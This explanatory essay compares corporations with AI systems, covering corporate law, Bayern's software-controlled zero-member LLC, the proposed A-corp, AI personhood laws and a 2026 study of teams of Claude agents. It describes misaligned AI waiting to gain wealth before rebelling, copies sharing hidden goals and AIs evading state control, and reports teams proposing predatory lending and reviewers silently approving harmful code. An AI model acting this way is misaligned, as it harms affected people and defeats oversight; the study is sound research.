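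Limited liability makes it safer to spread money across many companies run by strangers. Without it, an investor could lose their home if just one of those companies failed. Britain made this protection widely available in 1855. Limited liability also moves some of the risk to people outside the company. If a company with $1 million causes $10 million of damage, its victims may have to bear the other $9 million.

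The law also protects the company from its shareholders' debts. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000) that this protection matters more than limited liability. When a shareholder goes bankrupt, the creditors can take the shares but not the company's machines. A company can therefore keep a factory together for decades while its owners divorce, die or run out of money.

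Until the late nineteenth century, American companies generally couldn't own shares in other companies. New Jersey changed its law around 1889, and other states followed. Chains of companies now let people control much more money than they invest. Suppose a family owns 51% of company A, which has $100 million. Company A spends all of it on 51% of company B, and B spends all its money on 51% of company C. B then has about $196 million and C about $384 million. The family has put in only $51 million and is entitled to 13% of C's profits, but it can choose C's directors.

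### What Santa Clara and Citizens United decided

The judgment in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) did not make American corporations into people, although the case is famous for doing so. California taxed railroads on the full value of their property, while most other owners could first deduct their mortgages. The railroad argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws.

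Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices didn't want to hear arguments about whether this guarantee covered corporations, because they all believed it did. The court reporter included the remark in his summary. The judgment avoided the constitutional question. The railroad won because state officials had included the value of some fences in their assessment, which they had no authority to value.

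Two years later, in another case, the Supreme Court did state that corporations were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. Adam Winkler reports in *We the Corporations* (2018) that between 1868 and 1912 the Court heard 312 cases under the amendment about corporations and only 28 about African Americans, whom it was written to protect.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a non-profit corporation wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton on demand during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and trade unions from using their general funds to pay for such material shortly before an election. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the government may not ban corporations from political spending that they don't coordinate with a candidate. The same reasoning also applied to unions. The Court left in place the ban on corporations giving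 money directly to federal candidates, and it upheld the disclosure rules by eight votes to one.

The majority reasoned that political speech deserves protection whoever the speaker is, and that people don't lose this protection when they form an association. It did not say that a corporation has all the rights of a human being. Its reasoning assumes that there are people behind the corporation, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a company controlled entirely by software.

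### How much power do companies have now?

Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston tried to map who controls the world's large companies in *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011). They traced shareholdings among 43,060 transnational companies and estimated how much control each shareholder could have, including through chains of companies like the family's. They found that 147 closely connected companies could control nearly 40% of the economic value of all the companies in the sample, and that this group had almost complete control over itself.

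This is weaker evidence of a ruling clique than it sounds. About three quarters of the 147 were financial firms, many of which held shares on behalf of clients and seldom told companies what to do. The researchers measured how much control shareholders could have, not how much they used, and they didn't show that the 147 acted together. The data are also from 2007, and Lehman Brothers, one of the most powerful shareholders on the list, went bankrupt the following year.

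Lobbying is a more direct use of power. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimates that lobbying on American energy legislation in 2007 and 2008 changed a policy's chance of becoming law very slightly, but that the average return on the money spent was over 130%. Such small changes can be profitable because the policies are worth so much to companies. If a company spends $1 million to raise the chance of a $480 million subsidy by half a percentage point, it gains $2.4 million on average.

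Some estimates are much higher. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies lobbying for a temporary American tax break had saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. But their figure attributes the entire saving to lobbying, and they chose a campaign that had succeeded, which makes the return look higher than it would if failed campaigns were counted too.

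The best-known evidence on who influences American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the opinions of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income, and with the positions of major interest groups. When they put all three into one statistical model, wealthier people and interest groups had a substantial influence on which changes happened, while people on middle incomes had almost no independent influence. Business groups also had more influence than mass-membership groups.

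Critics have shown that this doesn't mean middle-income Americans usually lose. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that Gilens and Page's full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Someone at the 90th income percentile is also more likely to be a dentist than the owner of a large company. The finding about wealthier people is therefore weak evidence about corporate power, and the finding about business groups is more relevant.

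A company's influence may belong to whoever controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta's shares, but he has most of the votes because his shares carry extra ones, so he can decide which laws Meta lobbies for. When thousands of small shareholders own a company, its managers usually have more say than any one of them. An AI that wanted to use a company would have to replace whoever controls it, but wouldn't necessarily have to own any shares.

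### A company with no members

An AI can't generally own property or sign contracts for itself, but a company can do both. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a way to put the two together. He is a law professor at Florida State University, and his idea relies on the limited liability company, or LLC. This is a flexible American type of company that has "members" instead of shareholders and sets most of its own rules in a private operating agreement. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) gives the method in four steps:

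1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the computers that run the program and any rights over the software.
4. The founder leaves the LLC, which now has no members.

The program still isn't a legal person, but it controls one. It can buy a building or hire a lawyer in the company's name, and no human inside the company can overrule it. The program doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern suggests that a simple online broker of computing power could work this way. The program would need a way to respond to lawsuits, since a company that ignores one can lose by default, but the founder could arrange for a lawyer before leaving.

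The last step is controversial. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) argued that courts wouldn't let an LLC carry on after its only member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that courts don't let a definition override a statute's working provisions, and that New York's provisions allow an LLC to exist without members for a time. Virginia even allows an LLC to start without members.

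Bayern's stronger reply is that the last step is unnecessary. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both, so that each company still formally has a member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small fee to become members and require 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 of them promise to always vote no, the other 980 can never change anything. Both arrangements use ordinary features of LLC law, though most lawyers would probably find them strange. A court that wanted to forbid them would have to explain why it allows other companies to own each other or to require very large majorities.

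A software-run LLC might need only one permissive state to form in, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management. The LLC could then do business in other states. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on, but he wrote in 2019 on the University of Oxford's law blog that preventing such companies would take "a fundamental overhaul of business law".

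No court appears to have ruled on Bayern's method. His argument is more convincing about forming such a company than about protecting it from the authorities. Regulators can still fine it, and a state can ask a court to dissolve it. In the arrangement with 1,000 strangers, any of them could also complain to a judge.

### LoPucki's warning

Bayern argues that these companies are possible, and LoPucki (2018), a law professor at UCLA, argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that they would be dangerous. A company gives an algorithm a legal identity, which lets it trade with people who don't know that no human is in charge. LoPucki thinks the company could claim privacy, protection from unreasonable searches, and the right to spend money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in control of them.

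LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people because they can't be imprisoned and don't fear being caught. An anonymous company could, for instance, match hired killers with customers and launder the fees through other anonymous companies.

He argues that competition between governments makes this hard to prevent. American states earn fees from forming companies, so each has a reason to ask few questions, and most allow anonymous ownership. If one state banned companies run by algorithms, those companies could easily move to another. A state that doesn't know who controls its companies also can't tell which ones have no human controller. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware still requires little more than the address of a registered office and the name of an agent. A federal rule on reporting owners currently exempts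 companies formed in the United States.

Criminals already use anonymous companies, so an algorithm would gain no new legal power from one. The difference is that if no human controlled the algorithm, there would be nobody to arrest. The British state could threaten the East India Company's directors, but a state could stop such an algorithm only by taking its money or switching off its computers. This would be difficult if the algorithm had copied itself to several countries.

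Gervais and Nay, who work on law and AI, are more optimistic about LLCs that stay within the law. Most businesses won't deal with a company that has no liability insurance, and an AI that had to stay insured would have a reason to learn the law and obey it. This could work for an AI that wanted to run an ordinary business. LoPucki is mainly worried about AIs that don't want to, whose customers are unlikely to require insurance.

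### A company designed for AIs

Arbel and colleagues want to use the corporate form to control AIs. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI, as a way to tell AI agents apart. Its owners' names would go on a register, and it would hold property in its own name.

Control of the A-corp would depend on a secret digital key. The human owner would give the key to an AI manager, and the law would treat whatever the manager signed with it as an act of the A-corp. The manager could give other AIs more limited permissions, such as allowing one to read the company's emails and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the signature against a public register before accepting an order. It wouldn't have to know how many AIs were involved or whether they were copies of one model.

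If an AI caused harm while using an A-corp's permission to act, the victims could sue the A-corp and take its assets, including the money it needed to buy computing power. The A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that the AI had exceeded its instructions. The human owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could make them pay more if they had mixed the A-corp's money with their own, left it with too little capital, or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

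Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to end up with a consistent set of goals, although nobody would check its AIs' goals directly. An AI manager that gave full access to an AI with different goals could lose everything the A-corp owned, so it would have reason to share control only with AIs it trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Competition improves human companies slowly and unreliably, but A-corps might fail much faster, and the survivors could copy their AI managers exactly.

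The A-corp would be of little use if dangerous AIs could avoid it. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can't check its credentials first, and someone buying stolen goods may prefer an anonymous seller. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they deal with the public, and require businesses to check that they do.

### Would A-corps help a misaligned AI?

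An AI with harmful goals could behave well for years while its A-corp grew rich, and then use the money against people. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would look for resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. An AI that could make steady progress towards its goals lawfully would also have less reason to rebel. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal system would have a reason to help stop one that rebelled.

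These replies are convincing for an AI weaker than the state. Confiscation is a threat only while courts can enforce their orders, and an AI planning a takeover would wait until courts couldn't. Help from other A-corps is also uncertain. If many of them ran on the same model and training had given every copy the same hidden goal, they might join the rebel.

A human owner could take all of an A-corp's profits as dividends, and the AIs would gain nothing from running it well or obeying the law. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful AIs spend some of the A-corp's assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That would give the AIs more reason to obey the law, but it would also give a misaligned AI its own money to spend.

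Small A-corps could be a more immediate problem. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can earn another $20,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000. But the A-corp can lose at most the $70,000 it would then have, so its expected loss is only $7,000, and it takes the shortcut. Human companies with little money have the same incentive. Compulsory insurance would help, if the insurer could judge the risk well enough to charge for it.

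In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, will work well on AI agents that act very quickly, in huge numbers and for reasons nobody can interpret. The A-corp avoids part of this problem because it depends on the AIs responding to gains and losses, not on anybody understanding their reasoning. Arbel and colleagues don't test whether AIs would respond to fines as reliably as the proposal assumes.

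### What the law says now

Current law generally treats an AI as a tool of whoever uses it. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that an AI can't be the inventor on a patent application. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of a possible legal status for advanced robots, "electronic persons", but the EU has not created that status.

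Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI, as Idaho did in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, and that bills were pending in five other states. Legislatures can repeal such laws, so the essay exaggerates when it objects that they close the question permanently while research on AI minds continues.

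Supporters of these bills have different reasons. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The Ohio bill aims to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). It would also declare AI systems non-sentient, as would Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*. But consciousness is separate from legal personhood. Companies are legal persons, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

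Denying AI personhood does little to stop Bayern's method, because the legal person is the LLC, not the software. A ban on AI managing or controlling companies would be more effective, but it would also rule out A-corps unless the legislature made an exception for them. Wyoming and Tennessee have moved in the other direction by recognising organisations that govern themselves partly through software. If other states continued to let each state decide how its own companies are run, a ban in Ohio might not stop an AI from doing business there through a company formed in Wyoming.

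## Where does the comparison between corporations and AI fail?

An AI that did business through a Wyoming LLC would look like any other company on paper but might behave very differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky has listed ways companies fall short of a superintelligence. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, covers much of the same ground and concludes that companies are superintelligent in some respects and worse than one person in others.

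### Work that needs one mind

Yudkowsky grants that companies far outdo individuals on work that divides into parts. No Boeing engineer working alone could design an airliner as good as the company's. But companies gain much less on work that one person has to think through. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when computers still played it badly. The company could do little better than find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves.

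His other example is chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months, though he wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game. His opponents did so well partly because they began to coordinate. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was already the American women's champion, combined everyone's analysis into one constantly updated record, and the voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

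Crowds have had mixed results since then. In 2024 Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). The following year Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew with 143,000 people in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). That crowd had five coaches, but it still came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on its fifth move (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The draw suggests that Yudkowsky's example slightly understates what an organised group can do. But the group only matched one exceptional person, and it had about a day for each move.

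Miles uses a simple model to show why adding people to a problem helps so little. In the model, the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. A company asks several people for one idea each and uses the best. On average, the best idea scores about 131 with 10 people, 150 with 100 and 165 with 1,000, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. (Miles quotes lower averages, but these follow from his assumptions.)

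Real companies would gain even less, because colleagues often have the same ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. Miles thinks a human Go team would have rejected that move even if a member had suggested it. He concludes that the judgement of the people in charge limits how good a company's strategy can be. This is a little too strong, because companies can also test ideas. A drug company can discover in a trial that a treatment works even if its directors expected it to fail.

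Yudkowsky also points out that a company often pursues a worse plan than some of its own employees could suggest. Its share price may fall as soon as it announces a takeover, because investors can see it's a bad idea. A superintelligence wouldn't make mistakes that outsiders could spot so easily.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading guide as Grace's discussion of singletons, summarises Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that achieve far more together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice, just as people can do work that is beyond other animals.

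Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, an introductory guide to the field, though Bostrom reserves that term for groups far more capable than any that exist. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Einstein discovered general relativity, but 10,000 average physicists probably wouldn't have.

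One reader of AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* objected that many ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might work as one much greater mind. This may be possible, since brains consist of neurons that individually understand nothing. But employees have to explain things to each other in words, which is slow and loses a lot of detail. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to avoid this problem by putting more computing power into one large mind instead of adding members.

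Miles distinguishes how much work a system gets through from how long it takes to respond. Posting a disk full of data may move more per day than a slow internet connection, but the first file takes days to arrive. Companies can likewise get through a lot of work but are slow to respond. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter in a Target store. An employee can react immediately, but the company can add only the thinking it put into its procedures months or years earlier. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies.

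Each of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they may not stay separate. A company of people could in principle build a quality superintelligence, and several companies are trying to.

### People as parts

A company can train its staff and reorganise its departments, but it can't change how their brains work. Yudkowsky thinks companies show little interest even in the improvements they can make. Hardly any run internal prediction markets, in which employees could bet on whether a product will be ready on time. He suspects this is because the results would embarrass managers.

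Employees can also refuse. Yudkowsky points out that even the staff of tobacco companies, which sold a deadly product for decades, would have objected to being turned into paperclips. Personal interests restrain companies too. If a company could gain from the murder of a rival's chief executive, most of the gain would go to shareholders, while the manager who arranged the murder would risk prison.

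Finally, companies depend on others as strong as themselves. They need suppliers, customers and permission from governments, and the people they deal with think as fast as their own staff. A paperclip maximiser that could invent its own weapons and build its own factories wouldn't have to bargain with anybody.

### Which differences hold for the AIs of 2026?

Yudkowsky compared companies with an imagined superintelligence, and the AI systems of 2026 match only part of his description. The clearest difference between companies and AI is still that a developer can copy its best model exactly, while no company can copy its best engineer. The Indian textile plants couldn't even maintain their own good practices.

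AIs also respond much faster than people, as the elite debaters found. This advantage shrinks over longer projects. Training a new model still takes months, roughly as long as a company might need to develop a product.

Copies of today's AI systems don't cooperate perfectly, although Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence's copies to do so. Ord estimates that swarms lose about as much to poor coordination as human teams do, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack broke each other's holds and argued about it. Today's systems also don't work as one unlimited mind, since developers often split long tasks between agents, much as a company splits them between employees.

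AIs can refuse to take part in a crime, as employees can. At least one agent declined to join the attack, though most of the others on the message board took part. But copies of a model are likely to give the same answer, as in the example of the coup, so a company that used them for a crime might only have to persuade the model once.

AIs have begun to help develop their successors, while no company's workers have ever been able to redesign their own brains. But people still supervise this work, and no developer yet has a large enough lead that its AI wouldn't have to deal with rivals. In these two respects, AI has begun to differ from corporations as Yudkowsky described, but the difference is still far from complete.

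### Does a singleton or a swarm look more like a company?

The answer depends on the swarm, because agents with a common aim work together in a way that agents with different owners may not.

| Feature of companies | One AI as a singleton | A swarm with one aim | A swarm with many owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have aims of their own | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Coordination gets harder with size | Less so | Yes | Yes |
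| The whole reacts more slowly than one member | No | Yes | Yes |
| It has rivals of similar strength | No | Possibly | Yes, within the swarm |
| A government can overrule it | No | Only while the state is stronger | Usually, through the owners |

The kind of AI most like a corporation is a swarm whose agents have different roles but share one aim. A swarm with many owners is more like an industry, where no one decides what the whole group does. An AI singleton has little in common with a real company, because it has no quarrelling members and no one above it. It resembles the company in an economics textbook, which pursues one goal consistently, more closely than any real company does. Lessons from business history therefore apply better to swarms than to a singleton, for which models of a perfect profit-maximiser are more useful.

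### What if a company's computers count as part of it?

Defenders of the comparison can object that Yudkowsky and Miles describe companies without their computers. Miles does this deliberately, because including companies that use AI would make the comparison circular. But *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation, along with its staff. By that definition, Google DeepMind has been superhuman at Go since 2016, because AlphaGo belonged to it. Trading firms likewise react to prices far faster than a person can read them.

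This answers several of Yudkowsky's points. It also weakens the comparison in another way. The more a company's abilities come from AI, the less we can learn about its future from its past, since people made the decisions for nearly all of that time.

### "Society has coped with companies, so it will cope with AI"

People have drawn at least three conclusions from the comparison, and each needs an extra premise. The first, a reassuring one, appears in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, which calls companies sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been "a great force for good", and predicts that intelligent machines will be very different from the nightmare in films.

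In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace takes the usual argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to gradually take control of the future and leave it worthless. Corporations do cause serious problems, but hardly anyone expects that outcome, so Grace thinks the original argument proves too much.

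If we conclude from this that society will cope with AI, we are assuming that whatever restrains companies will also restrain AI. One restraint on companies is their small size. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly 0.03% of humanity. Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes concerned several hundred million AI copies, which no company could match.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with how fast AIs could multiply. Over a five-year lawsuit, a company that grows by 20% a year becomes 2.5 times as large. A population of AIs that doubled every four months would become about 33,000 times as large. A shortage of chips would almost certainly stop that growth well before then, but the court would still be judging something very different from what it had started with.

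Society hasn't always coped well with companies. Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, but the big American tobacco companies didn't reach their main settlement with the states until 1998. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. Society could survive such a slow response only because the harm, though enormous, didn't take away its ability to act.

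Governments may also be a better comparison for AI than companies. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that the most powerful organisations are likely to pose the greatest danger, and that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have fought two world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities. Humanity has survived these very powerful organisations so far, but their record is much less reassuring than that of companies.

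Grace anticipates the objection that companies are safer because they are made up of people, aren't clever enough or don't pursue their goals consistently. She replies that the argument about AI should then include these differences and show that AI lacks the same restraints. She is right. On some tasks, a company can also be more intelligent than people and have different goals, so it isn't enough to say that an AI would meet both conditions.

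Defenders of the comparison can add that society's protections will improve as AI does, partly because people can use AI to watch other AIs. Grace imagines AIs that try to increase Amazon's market share while mostly obeying the law. People might buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone would never be the best way to sell more. This is plausible while the AIs are weaker than the courts and rely on human customers, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an AI that the courts can't restrain and that doesn't need customers.

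### "Companies are the real danger, so AI risk is a distraction"

Chiang's essay points towards the second conclusion. According to *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*, he thinks we should worry less about machines becoming superintelligent and more about the ones we have already built, meaning companies.

AI risk is a distraction only if AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Comparing AI to corporations can't show this, because both could be dangerous. Slate Star Codex draws a parallel with Hollywood, where film stars campaign about global warming and some people have done awful things. Nobody would conclude that the real problem is Hollywood instead of global warming. The same post disputes Chiang's claim that fear of AI reflects the habits of Silicon Valley, because Bostrom developed the theory at Oxford and technology billionaires took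 it up only later.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the most extreme scenarios become much less likely. But others would remain possible, because Karnofsky's argument requires only AIs about as capable as skilled people, and people could gradually lose influence to AIs that were merely cheaper.

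Several commenters on Slate Star Codex offered a better defence of Chiang, saying that he was writing about capitalism and used AI only to illustrate it. One added that the organisations most likely to build a dangerous AI are companies that put money first, so making companies less ruthless would also make AI safer. This seems right, and the pressure on developers to release models quickly is a good example. But if corporate behaviour is one of the causes of AI risk, people who worry about either have a reason to worry about the other.

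### "Methods for governing companies can help govern AI"

The third conclusion is the most limited. It requires only that a particular method works through some feature that companies and AIs share, even if they aren't alike in general.

A company's auditors check its accounts against bank records because managers have reasons to lie. An AI that reports on its own work may also have such reasons, so it makes sense to check its reports against independent records, whether or not it resembles a manager in other ways. The threat of prison does not carry over to AI in the same way. Yudkowsky notes that much of the pressure on companies falls on directors and managers personally, and that they may obey the law even when the company would profit from breaking it. If an AI replaces the manager, there may be nobody left whose personal interests conflict with the company's.

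Sceptics can object that nobody knows in advance which features of corporations a method depends on. A method might seem to work because companies fear fines, when it depends on employees who report wrongdoing to the authorities. It would then fail on an AI organisation without such employees, even if the AIs were just as afraid of losing money.

The best reply is that the law has faced this problem before. Legislators and judges took rules about contracts, property and negligence that they had written for human beings and applied them to companies, which have no conscience and can't be imprisoned. Some of the rules carried over almost unchanged, but lawmakers had to invent substitutes for others, such as compulsory accounts and duties for directors. They took several generations to work out which rules needed replacing, and companies changed slowly enough for them to do so.

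## What happens when AI agents fill a company's roles?

The law had generations to adapt to companies partly because companies consist of people, who take years to train and can't be copied. A company that gave all its jobs to AI agents would have neither limit. Nobody has built a large company like this, but researchers have tested teams of AI agents on business tasks, and a few small shops already have AI managers.

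### The fully automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes how a company would work if AIs could do almost anything a person can. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and science, thinks most people focus on how smart each AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs have because they are software. Google could run a million copies of its best engineer. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and give it a thousand projects at once.

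Copying would make deep expertise cheap, because it spreads the cost of training across all the copies. If it took $1 billion to train an AI to be a superb chip designer, the training would cost only $1,000 per copy for a million copies. No company could spend $1 billion educating one human employee.

Patel expects management to change even more than engineering. He imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing power to run the mega-Sundar, since a single good decision could be worth billions.

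Such a firm would avoid several weaknesses of human companies. The Indian textile plants lost good practices when managers left, but an AI manager's replacement could be an exact copy. In the example of the $100 machine, head office had to rely on a forecast that a manager might have inflated. An AI chief executive that had seen everything the manager saw could make its own forecast. The firm could also clone itself to enter a new industry, which Gwern thought human companies couldn't do.

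A company staffed by AI agents might also grow much larger. Coase argued that companies exist because arranging every piece of work on the open market is costly, so they should expand when organising work internally becomes cheaper. But Patel doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because even a very well-informed planner needs profits and losses to show when its plans are wrong.

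Patel believes the principal-agent problem would disappear inside the firm, because every worker would share the chief executive's aim. But it would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AIs would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

He is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. The claim about shared aims seems especially doubtful, because workers with different jobs need different instructions, which can give even identical copies different goals.

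### One agent against a team of the same model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of copies of an AI model behaves as well as one copy working alone. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. They set 12 tasks in which making more money conflicted with treating people well.

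Ten of the tasks were for a simulated consultancy, each based on a large penalty that an American federal agency had imposed on a real company. The consultancy's agents worked as managers, specialists or interns and emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent had the same list of roles and had to imagine a discussion between them before writing its own proposal.

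In the clearest example, a fictional bank wants to make its consumer lending 25% more profitable within 18 months. Its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of some minorities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. The bank also wants to be able to defend its strategy against accusations of predatory lending.

Working alone, Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. The team proposed looking for customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000 and selling them loans designed for refinancing every 18 months. It also recommended preparing documents to justify this to regulators. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

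Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal usually gets close to full marks for ethics. But when the researchers removed all the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about a fifth of the original gap.

AI models did this scoring, and they might have rewarded cautious wording. The researchers therefore asked online workers to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team. The workers had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, however politely it was worded. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a gap that was still large but somewhat smaller than the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42. The workers had no special training in ethics, and only one of them rated each proposal.

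The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and programmers approved each other's code. The researchers measured the results directly by running the finished programs. One program had to choose 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular, and get as many views as possible. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. On average, the teams' news programs got more views but recommended more false stories. Their sepsis programs spent less per patient but missed more cases.

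### How a team loses sight of the rules

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. When a manager divided a task, it often passed on the practical instructions without the ethical limits. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents that only had to search the web or calculate revenue usually didn't. An agent working alone had to think about the whole problem, including the people affected.

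The agents that did object had little influence. Colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mainly from those willing to help. Other agents tried to help both sides by adding a warning or a compliance plan to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it.

Having agents review each other's work didn't solve the problem in the software team either. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that promoted false stories as much as possible. The reviewer had written a more balanced version, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the difference. The researchers suspect that having a reviewer made each agent less careful, because it assumed checking was someone else's job.

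Some of the harm looks more like a mistake than a choice. In another run, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program would limit misinformation, while a second agent wrote code that ranked articles higher if they seemed false. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for the single agent on the same run. Better communication might have prevented this, and Patel expects it to prevent such mistakes in future firms. It wouldn't have helped in the consultancy, where agents received the objections and ignored them.

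These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap. The researchers also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and several kinds of hierarchy. The structure had little effect, but the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered.

### Does the gap remain with better models?

The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

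| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, single agents and teams were both more careful with the newer model, by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed the same. Even in the consultancy, a few Opus 4.5 teams produced very unethical proposals for an election campaign and a car factory. The benefits of training one agent well can therefore carry over to a team, but a developer can't rely on this.

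The teams' business advantage shrank too, from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. This suggests that much of the older teams' success came from being willing to do what a single agent would not. The scoring also contributed, because the business graders were told to mark down proposals that switched to a more ethical problem. An agent that suggested financial education to the bank would lose business points, even if the bank would have been better off taking its advice.

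Results varied by developer. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, so there was little room for a gap. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

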